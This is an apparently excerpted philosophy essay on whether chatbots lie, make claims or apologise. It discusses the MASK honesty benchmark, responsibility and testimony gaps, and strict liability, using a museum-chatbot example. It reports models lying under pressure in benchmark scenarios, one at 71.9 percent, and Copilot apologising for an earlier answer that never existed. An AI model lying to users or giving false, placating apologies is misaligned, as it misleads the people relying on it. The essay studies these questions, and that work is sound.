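Later scores are often much higher. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished scenarios, lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96 percent, including 95 for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4 percent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying.

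One newer model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied in 71.9 percent of cases, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, although xAI had just adopted a limit of 50 percent for releasing a model. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant.

### Whether the models in MASK are lying

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". This presupposes that the *model* makes statements, believes things and has intentions, which is close to Cappelen and Dever's view of chatbots. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs couldn't lie on their definition. They treat consistent answers to neutral questions as evidence of belief, which is reasonable but controversial.

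They don't test for an intention to deceive, because they build it into the scenarios. If a user has a model draft a false press release, the user is the one who intends to mislead the public, and the model looks more like a ghostwriter than a liar. In 27 percent of the scenarios on Scale Labs' leaderboard, the standing instructions give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user a false story. These instructions are like the museum's, and someone who thinks companies assert through their chatbots would say that the company is lying.

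Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This is some evidence that the model could tell its statements were false, but an actor can also say after a play that his lines weren't true, so it doesn't show that the model was lying rather than playing a role.

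Someone who denies that chatbots lie can still use the results, because they show how often pressure changes a model's answer. A museum, for example, should want to know this before it lets a chatbot speak on its behalf.

### Löhr's speech-act responsibility gap

A speaker normally owes a correction to a particular person. Löhr points out that if a woman tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to him that this is true and that she has a good reason for saying it. She owes nothing to people outside the conversation. A drunk driver, by contrast, is accountable to society at large as well as to the people he injures.

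Philosophers have discussed "responsibility gaps" since Andreas Matthias described them in 2004. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and nobody else is a better candidate.

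Löhr thinks chatbots create a special gap of this kind, because a false claim or a broken promise leaves a particular hearer with nobody who owes him an answer. In another of his examples about a future Alexa, the owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and tell him that the device still has to learn. Löhr thinks Amazon doesn't owe the owner an answer for this failure, as with Alexa's false remark about the sunshine. Amazon couldn't control the failure and may not be able to explain it.

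He concludes that a company can't fulfill the duties that a chatbot's speech acts would create, which leaves two options. We could say that chatbots don't really speak, but he thinks we would then have no words for what they do. He prefers the second option, widening the notion of responsibility so that it applies to some chatbots.

The first option isn't as bad as he suggests. He himself says that ordering through today's Alexa can be understood the same way as clicking "order" on a website. We could similarly say that a chatbot displayed a false sentence. This doesn't account for people thanking chatbots or complaining to them, but make-believe may explain that.

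The second option wouldn't help the visitor much unless it changed what he could expect from the chatbot. We could train chatbots to correct themselves and explain their answers, and call this taking responsibility. But a chatbot can't refund his train fare, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view it has no interests that his loss of trust could harm.

A better reply is that a company can owe something to a particular person. Air Canada owed money to Moffatt and not to the other passengers. The museum can likewise write to this visitor, withdraw what its chatbot told him and give him the right hours. The museum may not be able to explain why the model answered "open", but a clerk who misreads a timetable often can't explain her mistake either.

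So the difficulty is mainly the company's lack of control, and the law can address that through strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was negligent, but under strict liability the false answer and his loss would be enough. Lawmakers could also require companies to correct their chatbots' false answers, whether or not the companies were at fault.

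Löhr allows that a new law can fill a responsibility gap, but says that passing one concedes that the gap existed. He could add that compensating a hearer isn't the same as having made the claim, which seems right. Strict liability settles who must make amends, and it would work equally well if nobody had asserted anything. But a company that had to pay for every false sentence might stop its chatbot from answering difficult questions, so a rule limited to subjects such as prices and opening hours would be easier to defend.

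### Sparrow and Flenady's testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady ask what a chatbot's answer gives its hearer a reason to believe. On the view they take from Brandom, machines can't assert because they can't be responsible for anything. They themselves deny that machines can be responsible because it makes no sense to speak of a machine's remorse or to punish it. They say a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

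They think people have overlooked this because somebody has usually already vouched for a machine. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies on its makers and on whoever approved it, as well as on the instrument itself. The gap is easier to see when the stakes are high. If soldiers routinely attack the targets an AI system lists, somebody has to answer for the claim that those are the right targets.

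"Worthless" is too strong, though. Sparrow and Flenady discuss Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. Brandom grants that we can infer from the squawk that something red is there. But we can't treat the parrot as having made a judgment, take over that judgment, or refer challenges to the parrot. The same is true of a thermometer and of a chatbot that has proved reliable.

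The testimony gap is therefore mostly the lack of anyone who must answer for a claim, and a named person can fill it by endorsing the claim. If the museum's answer carries the note "Checked by Ana Reis, visitor services, 3 May", Reis has made the claim to the visitor and must defend or withdraw it. Sparrow and Flenady think that a suitably qualified person can vouch for a machine in this way without fully understanding how it works, if she has watched it long enough to know that it is reliable. But if someone challenges her, answering "the machine said so" doesn't justify the claim and at best excuses her for having made it.

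Whether a false answer makes Reis wrong depends on what she endorses. If she has checked the answer about Mondays and it is false, she is wrong. If she has only vouched that the chatbot gets 99 out of 100 questions about visiting right, one visitor in a hundred may be misinformed while her statement remains true, and still nobody has claimed to those visitors that the museum was open. Checking each answer avoids this, but it isn't practical for a chatbot that answers thousands of people at once. An employee who approves hundreds of answers a day will hardly read them, and Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they couldn't vouch for.

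In the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that a model stakes no reputation on the text it generates, and that someone who posts this text under their own name can't fairly disown it later by saying that it was only generated. He adds that the text wouldn't be the poster's testimony even if models had minds. He concludes that nobody should share such text as though a person had written it.

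One commenter replied that much the same applies to a human ghostwriter, so the argument doesn't depend on assumptions about the minds of language models. That is a good point, but the comparison also shows how the gap can close, since a politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech makes its claims her own, and a poster who has checked a model's text can do the same.

Another commenter compared two posts. One gives a very long number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and anyone can verify it by calculation. The other collects war veterans' first-hand accounts of abuses. If a model wrote both, only the number would keep its value. A museum's opening hours are more like the number, because a visitor can check them without knowing who is responsible for the answer.

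### Apologies from a chatbot

A visitor who complains will probably get an apology from the chatbot itself. In *Chatbot apologies*, P. D. Magnus and colleagues describe starting a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to "help make things right", although nothing in the conversation showed that there had been an earlier answer.

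Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind, in which the person apologising, among other things, accepts blame for the wrong, regrets it and commits to not repeating it. At the other extreme is a rote apology, such as the recorded "We apologize for the delay" that a bank plays to waiting callers. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one, however closely it fits the complaint, because a chatbot lacks the self-awareness to regret its own actions and can't commit itself to reform.

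They also argue that make-believe can't rescue these apologies as it might rescue chatbots' claims. A user who pretends that a chatbot has told him when a film starts can learn something about the film, but if he pretends that it has apologised, he learns only about an imaginary speaker. They allow that this could change if a chatbot refused to apologise when it had made no mistake and apologised more profusely for serious ones, since its apologies would then carry information. For now, they worry that users will read too much into the words, and they mention the proposal that chatbots shouldn't use "I" at all.

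The apology in the bank's recording is the bank's own, so "I'm sorry about the wrong hours" might likewise be the museum's apology if the museum has authorised its chatbot to handle complaints. But the museum can hardly regret a mistake that nobody there has heard about, and it won't stop the chatbot from telling the next visitor the same thing. To apologise properly, someone on the staff would have to read the complaint, correct the hours and write to the visitor.
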